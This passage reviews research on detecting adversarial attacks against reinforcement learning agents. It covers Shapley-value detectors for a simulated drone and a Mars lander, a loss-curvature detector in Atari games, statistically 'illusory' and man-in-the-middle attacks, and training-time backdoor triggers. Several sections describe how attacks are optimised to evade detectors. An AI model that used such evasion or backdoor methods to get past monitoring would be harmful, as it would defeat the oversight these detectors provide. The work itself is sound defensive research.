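DeepSHAP works backwards through the network instead of evaluating every set of inputs. It compares each neuron's output on the current observation with its output on a reference observation from normal operation, and treats the neuron as linear between those two points. It then averages the results over many reference observations.

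For example, a common type of neuron outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the total is −1 on the reference observation, so the output is 0. In the current observation, one input raises the total by 1 and another raises it by 3, so the total and the output are both 3. DeepSHAP divides the output in proportion to these increases, giving 0.75 to the first input and 2.25 to the second. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5, because the first input alone would leave the output at 0.

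An error like this could mislead someone who wants to know why the drone turned. It matters less for a detector, a second network trained on the approximate values, because detection only requires that those values differ between clean and attacked observations.

### The idea began with image classifiers

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built a detector of this kind for image classifiers in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*. They calculated a Shapley value for each combination of a class and a neuron in a late layer of the network, and called the list of values a signature. In one example, an attack pushed a classifier towards calling a car a cat. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but its signature mixed patterns typical of cars with patterns typical of cats.

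Fidel and colleagues think this happens because small changes leave robust features, such as a car's wheels, largely intact. The attack exploits fragile patterns that people don't notice, so the classifier's decision depends on those patterns more than usual.

Their detector had an AUROC of about 0.97 on small photographs and on handwritten digits, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC hardly changed for kinds of attack that were absent from training. However, Hickling and colleagues report that the detection rates for individual attacks ranged from 12.6% to 100%, with most above 90%.

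### The drone and the attack

The drone is a quadcopter in AirSim, a flight simulator. It must fly past obstacles to one of two goals, each 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to one side. The policy, trained with DDPG, sets the forward speed and the turn rate. Its inputs are the bearing and distance to the goal and the five most recent depth images, whose pixels represent distances measured by a laser scanner.

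The attacker alters only the depth images, using FGSM repeated 20 times with a step size of 1. The published formula does not clip the result to a perturbation budget, so a pixel could change by as much as 20. If pixels run from 0 to 255, that is 8% of the range.

Hickling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the policy's command by at least a third. The attack succeeded at most 61.1% of the time, however strong they made it. Its effect depended on the distance to the nearest obstacle. It changed the turn rate by about 25 degrees per second at 3 metres, about 53 at 2 metres and, for most bearings to the goal, about 62 at 1.5 metres. At 1 metre it had no effect, apparently because the obstacle filled the image.

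Attacking a single step did little harm because the drone soon recovered. Hickling and colleagues therefore attacked for five steps at a time, starting at random moments, and the drone completed the course in only 35% of flights.

The 35% completion rate under attack is best compared with the 80% rate on clean flights without an obstacle-avoidance aid. With the aid, the drone completed 97% of clean flights. The aid is an artificial potential field, which adds a push away from nearby obstacles and a pull towards the goal to the policy's commands. The attacked flights seem to have been flown without it, since the paper gives the fall as 45 percentage points. Comparing 35% with 97% would combine the effect of the attack with the effect of removing the aid.

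The paper does not report attacked flights with the aid on, which would have been a useful test. If the aid took the obstacles' positions from the original laser readings rather than the altered images, it might prevent many of the collisions without a detector.

### Two detectors

The first detector uses a Shapley value for each of the more than 300,000 pixels in the five depth images. A program turns these values into pictures, with one colour for pixels that favour a right turn and another for those that favour a left turn. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a type designed for images, then classifies the pictures as clean or attacked. In a clean flight, the strongest values should lie along the edges of obstacles. Hickling and colleagues expected an attack to weaken these edges and give more importance to the pixels it had disturbed. They first tried a simpler, fully connected network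 like the one Fidel and colleagues had used, but it was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second detector needs far fewer values because Hickling and colleagues split the policy's network in two. The first half reduces the depth images to 48 numbers, and the second half combines these with the goal's bearing and distance to produce a command. DeepSHAP analyses only the second half, so it calculates 48 values for the images. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is designed for sequences, checks these values over ten consecutive steps for unusual changes.

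| | CNN on pixel values | LSTM on hidden-layer values |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values per step | over 300,000 | 48 |
| Accuracy on training data | 99% | 95% |
| Accuracy on validation data | 90% | 91% |
| Accuracy in the final test | 80% | 90% |
| Time to calculate Shapley values | 13.33 seconds | 0.019 seconds |
| Time to run the detector | 0.162 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

The abstract compares 80% for the CNN with 91% for the LSTM, but the CNN's figure comes from the final test and the LSTM's from validation. The LSTM led by ten points in the final test but by only one in validation. Some of the lead may come from better training data. The LSTM learned from 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples recorded during simulated flights, while the CNN learned from 5,000 states taken from the policy's own training.

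The detectors differ much more clearly in speed. The policy takes about 0.056 seconds to choose a command and the LSTM detector adds 0.02 seconds, so the drone could check every step and still make about 13 decisions a second. For the CNN detector, the text of the paper gives about 21 seconds per step instead of 13 seconds. Either time would be too slow, since at 21 seconds the drone would finish the course after a single check.

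Both detectors use only the Shapley values for the turn rate, because the drone nearly always flew at full speed and the values for forward speed hardly varied. An attack that changed the speed but not the direction could therefore go undetected.

### What an accuracy of 90% could mean

In the final test, a program created a clean and an attacked version of each observation, so half of the samples were attacks. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 90% means that the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 20%. The detector might miss 18% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 2% of clean steps, or the other way round. An operator would regard these as very different detectors. Hickling and colleagues recorded which kind of error each one was but published only the total. (AD3's scores are for whole games, so they can't be compared with an accuracy per step.)

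Hickling and colleagues suspect that the CNN missed attacks that barely changed the policy's command. This explanation fits the CNN's 80% accuracy well, because a detector that caught only the 61.1% of attacks with a large effect and never raised a false alarm would be 80.6% accurate. Such a detector's errors would mostly be harmless, because the missed attacks would do little to the drone. But other combinations of errors would also give 80%, including some with many false alarms.

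The LSTM's two error rates add up to 20%, so it must have detected at least 80% of the attacks. If about 61% of the attacks had a large effect, as before, it must also have detected many of the others, which raises its accuracy but does little for safety.

Precision would also be lower in use, where attacks are rarer than in this balanced test. If the LSTM's errors were split evenly between false alarms and missed attacks, and an attacker interfered with one step in a hundred, only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

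Attack timing could also affect the results. The attacks that reduced course completion lasted five steps, so they would fill at most half of the LSTM's ten-step window. The paper does not report how often the detector caught these short attacks. In an example flight, the drone was already steering around an obstacle by step 8, before the LSTM had its first full window.

All of these results come from one attack method at one strength. Fidel and colleagues had shown that their detector worked on unfamiliar attacks, but Hickling and colleagues did not repeat that test for the drone.

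### Does the explanation add anything?

A program calculates the 48 Shapley values from the 48 hidden-layer numbers, the bearing and the distance. The second half of the network already receives all of these, so the Shapley values add no information. They may still make an attack easier to recognise, because they highlight the numbers that affect the turn and play down the rest.

If the same LSTM also reached 90% when trained directly on the 48 hidden-layer numbers, without DeepSHAP, the Shapley values would be unnecessary. Hickling and colleagues do not report this comparison, or one with a detector that takes the depth images as input.

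Fidel and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the Shapley values help. They cite an earlier detector for image classifiers that used the raw outputs of hidden layers. Its accuracy averaged 87% on the kinds of attack it had trained on and was much lower on others. Their own detector worked equally well on both kinds. But the two experiments used different networks and attacks, so the gap may have other causes.

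### After the alarm

Hickling and colleagues write that there is "no real recourse" once their detector has found an attack. The simplest response is to stop the drone and let it hover. That would prevent some crashes, but a drone that hovered until its battery ran out would still fail to complete the course.

Without the avoidance aid, the policy completes 80% of clean flights. Hickling and colleagues did not fly the course with the detector connected to the controls, so it is unknown how many of those flights a false alarm would have interrupted. Even a low false-alarm rate per step could stop many flights, because the detector checks at every step.

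One possible fallback after an alarm is to ignore the policy and let the avoidance aid guide the drone using the original laser readings. This would work only if the attacker could alter the images but not the readings, and if the aid could steer the drone safely by itself. A mistaken switch to the aid would then disrupt normal operation much less than a mistaken stop.

### A lander that cannot stop

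Later work from the same group at City, University of London gives a better idea of the false-alarm rate. *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024) applies the LSTM method to a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft on Mars using only a downward-facing camera. The policy's network reduces two camera images to 16 numbers. DeepSHAP calculates 16 values for each of the three directions of thrust, and the LSTM processes these three lists in turn, so it can classify each decision without waiting for ten.

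Without an attack, the policy landed successfully in all 300 test episodes. Wang and Aouf then attacked it with FGSM for up to 30 consecutive steps, starting at a random moment, and ran 30 landings at each strength:

| Per-step budget ε | Successful landings | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 0% | 99.6% |
| 15/255 | 3% | 99.8% |
| 10/255 | 20% | 99.4% |
| 5/255 | 40% | 98.9% |
| 1/255 | 100% | 84.0% |

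Wang and Aouf do not give a false-alarm rate either, but their results suggest it is low. The number of false alarms before an attack begins can't depend on the attack's strength. At the four higher strengths, the detector was wrong on about 1% of images or fewer, counting both false alarms and missed attacks. So unless very few of the images were clean, false alarms must have been rare, and the drop to 84% came mainly from missed attacks.

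Those missed attacks did no harm, because every landing at that attack strength succeeded. The attacks the detector caught at that strength are more of a concern, because aborting at each alarm would have stopped landings that succeeded despite the attack. A lander would also run out of fuel if it hovered while engineers investigated. Wang and Aouf leave the question of how to respond to an alarm for future work.

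The detector's high accuracy also depends on familiar test conditions, since its training data included FGSM attacks at the same five strengths. Wang and Aouf expect calculating 16 values per direction to be fast enough for a real landing, but they give no timings.

Some evidence suggests that the method can cope with real camera images. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) used it to protect a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation but is not a policy, since it chooses no actions. They trained the detector on computer-generated images, then tested it on photographs of a scale model in a laboratory. Its accuracy averaged 99.2% in simulation and 96.3% on the photographs, where it was 90.4% for the weakest attack.

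### Cheaper Shapley values and other recent work

In November 2025, Beechey and Şimşek published FastSVERL, a faster way to calculate Shapley values for a policy. It trains one network to estimate how likely the policy is to take each action given only some of its inputs. A second network learns from these estimates and, once trained, outputs the Shapley values for all inputs in a single pass. Replacing the first network with random samples halved the training time in one test.

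Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with up to 36 inputs. That is close to the 48 values in the drone's hidden layer but far below the 300,000 pixel values of the CNN detector. They considered only agents that choose from a list of actions, although they expect the method to extend to continuous actions.

Speed is no longer the main problem for the LSTM detector, since DeepSHAP takes only 0.019 seconds. FastSVERL could in principle make a pixel-based detector practical, but it may be inaccurate on attacked observations. Beechey and Şimşek prove that an ideally trained version gives exact Shapley values for states that the policy visits. An attacked observation may not resemble any of these states, so the network would have to extrapolate. The resulting values might look odd enough to reveal the attack or normal enough to hide it, and no experiment has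 yet tested which is more likely.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a set of tests for agents that learn a model of their environment, provides some support for the basic idea behind these detectors. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, it compares maps of the image regions that influenced four agents' actions, with and without an attack. The maps could change even when the image looked almost the same. The comparison covers only one frame of one task and does not test a detector.

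How much a perturbation changes the explanation depends on the policy. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a limit on how far a small perturbation can move the Shapley values of an agent built from kernels, which are functions that measure similarity. If a policy's output changes little under small perturbations, a detector would have a smaller change in the Shapley values to detect, but attacks would also do less harm.

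Other researchers use explanations to repair a policy's behaviour, a step missing from the drone and the lander. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a defence for competitive games in which an opponent behaves strangely to confuse the agent. The researchers compared games the agent won with games it lost, found the moments when the opponent's behaviour misled it, and hid the opponent from the agent at those moments. The agent then won much more often. On the drone, a similar repair might hide the image regions with suspicious Shapley values and let the policy steer by the rest. But if a false alarm hid a real obstacle, the drone could fly into it.

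## Detectors against an attacker who knows them

The tests of the drone and lander detectors did not include an attacker who knew about the detector. Such attackers have often defeated detectors for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found attacked images much harder to detect than researchers had believed. Many of the methods failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them.

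Detect-and-denoise was tested against informed attackers, but a later detector faced a more demanding test. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen presented it in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023). It examines how the policy's loss changes near each observation. They describe their method as the first to detect attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies, although a detector based on visual foresight appeared six years earlier.

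### How the loss bends around an observation

Let π(a|o) be the probability that the policy gives action a on observation o, and let a* be the action it prefers there. The detector uses the loss

J(o) = −ln π(a*|o)

which is zero when the policy is certain of its choice and rises as it becomes less certain. The gradient g of this loss gives a straight-line prediction for nearby observations. If the observation changes by v and a* stays fixed, the loss should become roughly J(o) + g·v. The detector takes a small step

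v = h · sign(g) / ‖g‖₂

where h sets the size, and measures how far the actual loss is from the prediction:

L(o) = J(o + v) − J(o) − g·v

The next term in the Taylor expansion of J is ½vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. L therefore estimates how the loss curves in the direction v. It is positive if the loss curves upwards, as in a bowl, and negative if it curves downwards.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen would ideally look for the direction in which the loss bends downwards most sharply, but H has nearly 800 million entries for a Pong observation of 28,224 numbers. They calculate L instead, which takes only one gradient and two passes through the network.

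The designer first runs the agent without an attacker and records the mean and standard deviation of L. The detector then raises an alarm when L is more than t standard deviations from that mean, and the designer chooses t to get an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose L averages −0.08 on clean observations, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An observation with L = −0.01 is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it sets off the alarm if t is 3.

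### Why attacked observations score higher

An attacker looks for an observation close to the original, o₀, that makes the policy prefer a wrong action. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen treat this as minimising the loss for the wrong action plus a penalty for distance, such as (c/2)‖o − o₀‖². If the search ends at a local minimum, the total cannot curve downwards in any direction there. This penalty curves upwards by c, so the loss can curve downwards by at most c.

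A successful attack makes the policy prefer the wrong action, so the detector examines the same loss that the attacker minimised. A clean observation comes from the game and has not been adjusted to reduce that loss. Training also minimises a loss, but it does so by adjusting the network's weights, not the observations.

This argument limits the downward curve at attacked observations but does not show that clean observations curve downwards more, which the detector also needs. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, where L was usually negative on clean observations and clearly higher on attacked ones. The limit is also weak when c is large. FGSM takes only one step, so it need not end at a local minimum, yet it was the easiest attack to detect.

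### Detection rates in Atari

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested DQN-type agents in seven games: Riverraid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. They set the false-alarm rate to 1% of clean observations. The table shows the share of attacked observations that the detector caught:

| Attack | Lowest of the seven games | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
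| FGSM in several steps, with momentum | 91.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5% | 96.4% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 86.0% | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3% | 85.5% | 98.8% |
| Elastic net | 68.7% | 80.0% | 94.3% |

The last two attacks search for the smallest change that works, which makes them harder to detect. A 2019 detector designed for image classifiers caught at most 12% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks in any game.

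A false-alarm rate of 1% per observation produces about 20 false alarms in a full game of Pong. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen do not say what the agent should do after an alarm or how much reward it earns with the detector on.

They then optimised attacks to fool the policy and the detector together. One approach had already broken the 2019 detector and again cut its detection rate to below 2%, while the new detector still caught between 86% and 99%. A modified Carlini-Wagner attack did better:

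| Game | Ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack | Attack optimised against the detector |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |

The detector still works to some extent, but in Alien and Seaquest it now misses more than half of the attacked observations. Even these results may overstate how well it works. Attacks that were harder to detect also changed the agent's actions less often, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only those that lost at most 10% of their effect. A real attacker might accept a bigger loss to avoid detection. The detector's designers also ran the attacks themselves, and other researchers might find better ones.

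An attack that lasts several steps gives the detector several chances to catch it. If a system reacted only to at least two alarms within ten steps, and the detector's errors were independent, even the Seaquest detection rate of 38.1% would catch 94% of ten-step attacks, and the system would react to only 0.4% of clean ten-step periods. Successive frames look alike, so the errors are probably not independent and the real figures would be worse. An attacker who altered only one or two crucial observations would usually escape.

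### Attacks that look statistically normal

Detectors generally catch newer attacks less often than older ones. For example, in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two detectors tested on Pong caught 83% and 77% of observations altered by FGSM, but only 45% and 35% of those altered by a new attack. The paper gives no false-alarm rates.

Some attacks are impossible to detect from observations and actions alone. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, consider an attacker who gives the agent's experience under attack exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then zero, so no test can do better than guessing. This restriction usually reduces the damage the attacker can do, because the most harmful observations may be ones the agent rarely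 sees in normal use.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested attacks that kept the divergence small in Cartpole and three other control tasks. A detector tuned to a 3% false-alarm rate caught older attacks nearly every time but rarely caught the new ones. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks had similar difficulty. These attacks can make large changes to an observation, as long as the sequence of observations still looks plausible.

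### The man-in-the-middle attack

To imitate normal operation, an attacker must first learn what it looks like. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how much the attacker must learn to escape detection. Their agent is "model-free", meaning it has learned Q-values but has no explicit model of the machine it controls.

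The attacker takes over the connection between the agent and the machine. At first, the attacker only listens and builds a model of how the machine responds to each action. Later, the attacker sends the agent false states from this model while steering the real machine towards disaster. The agent keeps choosing actions that would be sensible if those states were real.

A small change to an observation still lets the agent's action reach the environment, but in this attack the agent no longer controls the machine, and the invented state it sees may be unrelated to the real one. Smoothing certificates don't apply because they only cover changes up to a fixed size, and this attacker has no such limit. The attacker's only handicap is an imperfect model of the machine.

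### The Bellman deviation test

The test relies on the Bellman equation, which correct Q-values satisfy. The Q-value of action u in state x equals the average, over all possible next states x′, of the reward r plus the discounted value of x′:

Q(x, u) = average of [r + γV(x′)]

Here V(x′) is the highest Q-value in x′, and γ discounts later rewards, as in S-DQN's training loss. After each step, the agent calculates the deviation

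d = Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′)

A single deviation is weak evidence of an attack, because the next state is partly random. The test therefore averages d for each state-action pair and ignores pairs with too few visits. Let e be an upper limit on the error in the agent's Q-values. Without an attack, each average eventually settles within (1 + γ)e of zero, since Q contributes an error of at most e and γV at most γe. The test raises an alarm if any average is further from zero than that.

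Under attack, the next states come from the attacker's model. Suppose that in the real environment an action leads to an outcome worth 5 with probability 0.6 and one worth 3 with probability 0.4, where each value includes the reward and the discounted future value. The true average is 4.2. If the attacker's model treats the two outcomes as equally likely, the average under attack is 4.0. The difference of 0.2 is the drift for that state-action pair.

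Let Φ be the smallest drift over all pairs. Each average deviation is then at least Φ − (1 + γ)e from zero during an attack. The normal and attacked ranges cannot overlap if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)e

Rani and Franceschetti call this the *information advantage* condition. When it holds, the probability that the test detects the attack without false alarms approaches 1 as the agent collects more data. With γ = 0.4 and e = 0.05, normal averages stay within 0.07 of zero and Φ has to exceed 0.14, so a drift of 0.2 is large enough.

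### When the attacker knows too much

Suppose the attacker listens for longer and improves its estimate from 0.5 to 0.58. The drift falls to 0.04, and the average deviation under attack could be anywhere between 0 and 0.11. Most of that range can also occur in normal operation, so the test may never raise an alarm. It still won't raise false alarms in the long run, because the threshold depends only on the agent's own error. Lowering the threshold might catch the attack, but could also cause false alarms in normal operation.

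The condition is stricter than it needs to be for most agents. It uses the smallest drift because an agent might visit only the pair where the attacker's model is best. An agent that visits many pairs can detect the attack from any one of them. However, the test can miss a bad model. If two next states have the same value, the attacker can get their probabilities completely wrong without changing the average.

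Both sides' errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so the agent needs learning time proportional to the attacker's to keep its advantage. By Rani and Franceschetti's formula, the required time also grows with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. This factor is about 9 for γ = 0.4 but about 4 million for γ = 0.99, a common setting in games. The formula probably exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out the increase in drift that a higher γ can cause.

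The paper presents the proportional learning time as a limit on every possible detector. But its proof uses the information advantage condition, which applies only to the Bellman deviation test. A different test, such as one that compares how often each next state occurs, might need less data.

An attacker can also switch the attack on and off. If it is active for a share ν of the time, normal steps dilute the deviation, much as they do in AD3, and the condition becomes νΦ > 2(1 + γ)e. With a drift of 0.2 in the example, the guarantee no longer holds if the attack is active less than 70% of the time. For the same drift, catching an attack that is active 10% of the time rather than all the time requires Q-values ten times as accurate, and so about 100 times as much training.

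Rani and Franceschetti tested the theory on a random walk with 11 positions, where the agent earns the most reward in the middle. When the agent trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker for 1,000, the test raised no alarm in normal operation and detected the attack. They then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of training times. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

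The guarantee has no time bound, so the real machine could fail before the averages settle. The method needs many visits to the same states, which a Pong agent playing from pixels would not get. It also needs a reliable upper bound on the error in the Q-values, which designers of large networks rarely have. Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks and continuous states for future work.

### Triggers planted during training

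In the attacks described so far, the policy is sound and the attacker interferes only after training. A backdoor attack instead corrupts the training, so that the policy plays normally until it meets a trigger, such as a small pattern on the screen, and then plays badly. In a two-player game, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent.

With a planted trigger, the attacker does not have to search for a harmful change to each observation, so the argument about curvature does not apply. If the trigger is an opponent's moves, the agent may see the true state perfectly and still fail. A smoothing certificate covers a planted pattern only if the pattern fits within the episode budget. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels can change a single frame by up to 3 in ℓ2 norm, while CAMP's largest gains in Atari were at budgets of 0.4 or less for a whole game.

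Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, look for steps that differ from the agent's normal behaviour. They record 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that measures how uncertain its own predictions are. The model is fairly certain about behaviour that resembles its training data and uncertain about anything unfamiliar. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example at distance D, the uncertainty is

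1 − exp(−D²/w²)

where w sets how far the example's influence reaches. It is 0.22 at a distance of half w and 0.98 at twice w.

The model takes a complete episode as input, but a detector has to assess each step before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to endings from many recorded episodes. It calculates the current step's uncertainty with each ending and averages the middle half of the results. It needs only the agent's observations and actions, not access to the network.

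Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty than normal ones, but they assume that triggered steps lie further from the clean examples, so the main evidence is experimental. PolicyGuard had an average AUROC of 0.856 for on-screen triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 in four simulated robot contests where the triggers were opponents' moves. STRIP, a detector designed for image classifiers, reached 0.900 in the Atari games, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. When the attacker stored the bad behaviour in a separate policy that the trigger switched on, STRIP did no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

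Against a recent backdoor attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. That would mean roughly 200 false alarms in a full game of Pong. These results are too inaccurate for an automatic emergency stop. Guo and Huang found that a triggered Atari agent usually needs at least seven bad steps in a row to fail, so a system could wait for several alarms before acting.

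Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector. In two robot contests, they chose bad actions that looked normal to the detector and tried to train them into the policy. The backdoor failed when they corrupted 40% or less of the training. Above that, it worked, but the policy played noticeably worse without the trigger and the detector's uncertainty rose. In Breakout, an on-screen trigger optimised against the detector lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.869 to 0.837. In these tests, they updated the detector after designing the attack, so an attacker who knew the final version might do better.

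PolicyGuard raises alarms but does not respond to them, and it was tested only in simulation. It also needs a clean environment similar to the one where the agent will work, because a change of surroundings could look as unfamiliar as a trigger.

### Tested protection and proved protection

A detection rate applies only to the attacks it was measured on. In the game Alien, the rate for Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector fell from 94.5% to 44.5% when only the attack changed.

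*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to doubt very high detection rates. If a detector either rejects or correctly labels every image altered by up to ε, it can be turned into a classifier that correctly labels every image altered by up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an altered image, a program searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, so the detector must label it correctly.

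The search would take far too long in practice, but its existence implies that a detector this reliable would contain nearly everything needed for a robust classifier. Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors and found that the detection rates claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The claimed rates were so high mainly because most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks. The theorem is about image classifiers, but a policy that picks one action from a list faces much the same problem at each step.

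Certified results closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison was right on 39% of images for changes up to 4/255, while a certified detector reached 37% for changes up to 8/255. The option to reject an image therefore roughly doubled the size of change that the proof covered, at similar accuracy.

A smoothing certificate holds against any attack within its budget, including attacks not yet invented, but guarantees nothing beyond that budget. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that smoothing raised reward under attack by an average of 61% at a per-step budget of 0.05, but by only 15% at 0.2. Detectors can still help with larger changes. The attack that shifts every pixel in Pong by 0.01 is far too large for existing certificates, while Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's detector caught every observation altered by FGSM in that game. However, that result doesn't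 guarantee that the detector would catch other attacks.

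## How each defence loses reward when nobody is attacking

A run-time defence can lower reward in four ways when nobody is attacking. Added noise can hide details the policy needs. A false alarm can change an action or end an episode that was going well. An observation that the defence substitutes for the original can be slightly wrong. The defence can also take so long to compute that the action comes too late.

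The table lists the published clean rewards. Rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 are averages over several tasks, rescaled as in the S-DQN experiments.

| Defence | Task and agent | Clean reward without it | Clean reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Four tasks, DQN and DDPG | Plots only | Plots only |
| CROP | Four tasks, DQN | Plots only | Plots only |
| Noise added at run time | Three Atari games, plain DQN | 1.000 | 0.424 |
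| Noise added at run time | Two robots, plain PPO | 0.870 | 0.783 |
| S-DQN | Three Atari games | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| S-PPO | Two robots | 0.870 | 0.929 |
| CAMP | Five tasks, DQN | Only for agents trained without noise | Plots only |
| Smoothing at run time | Path-finding robots, PPO | 95.8% | About 65% |
| Visual foresight | Pong, DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Visual foresight | Freeway, DQN | 34.0 | 32.0 |
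| Detect-and-denoise | Five robots, TD3 and PPO | 100% | 97% on average |
| AD3 | Three Atari games | 21.0 in Pong, 34.0 in Freeway (DQN) | Not reported |
| Shapley-value detector | Drone | 80% of flights | Not reported |
| Shapley-value detector | Mars lander | 100% of landings | Not reported |
| Curvature detector (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | Seven Atari games | Not reported | Not reported |
| PolicyGuard | Atari games and robot contests | Not reported | Not reported |

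Most of the gaps belong to detectors that only raise an alarm, whose designers mostly left the response open.

### Where the reward goes

Much of the loss from smoothing comes from using networks that were never trained with noise. In Pong, the plain DQN lost 41.8 points when noise was added, and Sun and colleagues recovered all but 0.6 of them with a denoiser. Information destroyed by the noise can therefore account for at most 0.6 points of the loss. In RoadRunner, the denoiser recovered about 17,800 of the 18,700 points lost.

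A detector's false alarm usually loses little reward if it only replaces an observation, but one that ends the episode loses all the reward still to come. For AD3, this loss can be roughly estimated. In Pong, its false-alarm rate should be below 4% per game, and no alarm can come before step 580, when the agent has usually won five or six points. Suspending the game would then lose about 15 of the 21 points in fewer than 4% of games, or at most 0.6 points per game on average. In Breakout, the DQN agent may face a false alarm in about 40% of clean games, possibly as early as step 84. If those games were suspended, the agent could lose nearly 40% of its clean reward.

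The table doesn't include reward lost to computing delay, because a simulated game normally pauses until the agent acts. A real machine keeps running while the agent computes. In Pong, Tekgul and Marchal's undefended DQN responds in less than 0.001 seconds, but an S-DQN agent using 100 noisy copies would act about seven frames late. Using fewer copies avoids most of the delay, and Kumar and colleagues' defence needs only one.

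### How false alarms add up

A detector that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm with probability f at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one in H steps is

1 − (1 − f)ᴴ

For f = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The last column of the table assumes that the agent earns reward at a steady rate and that the first alarm ends the episode.

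| False-alarm rate per step | Chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps | Average reward kept if the alarm stops the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 63% |
| 1% | Over 99.99% | 10% |

A detector that can stop a 1,000-step episode needs a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 steps to keep nearly all of the clean reward. A few dozen test episodes are too few to confirm a rate that low.

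Errors are rarely independent, because successive observations look alike. Suppose false alarms come in runs of ten, with the rate still at 0.1% of steps. A 1,000-step episode then contains 0.1 runs on average, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%, compared with 63% if false alarms were independent. Clustering therefore helps a system that stops at the first alarm. A system that replaces suspect observations gains nothing, because the average number of false alarms is unchanged, and it may do worse if ten substitutions in a row do more harm than ten separate ones.

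A designer can also require several alarms close together before the defence responds. With independent errors at 0.1% per step, the chance of two false alarms within ten steps of each other in a 1,000-step episode is about 0.9%. But if the alarms come in runs of ten, every run meets the requirement and the chance stays at 9.5%. The requirement filters out isolated errors but not persistent ones, such as those caused by an unusual scene that lasts several steps.

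AD3 compares all the actions so far with normal play, so its result barely changes from one step to the next. Multiplying its per-step false-alarm rate by the length of the game would therefore greatly overstate the number of separate alarms. The only reliable way to measure false alarms for such a detector is to play many complete games without an attack and count how many contain an alarm.

### How often attacks must occur for a defence to pay

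Whether a clean loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of episodes with an attack. Compared with the undefended agent, the defended one loses L in each clean episode and gains G in each attacked one, so its average reward changes by

qG − (1 − q)L

This is zero at the break-even frequency

q* = L / (L + G)

If attacks are more frequent than q*, the defence raises the average reward. If they are rarer, it lowers it.

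The break-even frequencies below are new calculations from the published averages, not results that the papers themselves report.

| Defence and attack | L | G | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-PPO, worst of four attacks | −0.059 | 0.094 | Pays even without attacks |
| S-DQN, PGD at ε = 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.818 | 1.3% |
| S-DQN, PGD at ε = 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.377 | 2.8% |
| Visual foresight on Freeway, FGSM at ε = 0.01 | 2.0 | 32.6 | 6% |
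| Visual foresight on Freeway, OSFW(U) at ε = 0.01 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 9% |
| Visual foresight on Freeway, OSFW(U) at ε = 0.05 | 2.0 | 0 | Never pays |
| Detect-and-denoise on HalfCheetah (TD3), "optimal" attack | 855 | 7,157 | 11% |
| Plain PPO with added noise, worst of four attacks | 0.087 | 0.006 | 94% |
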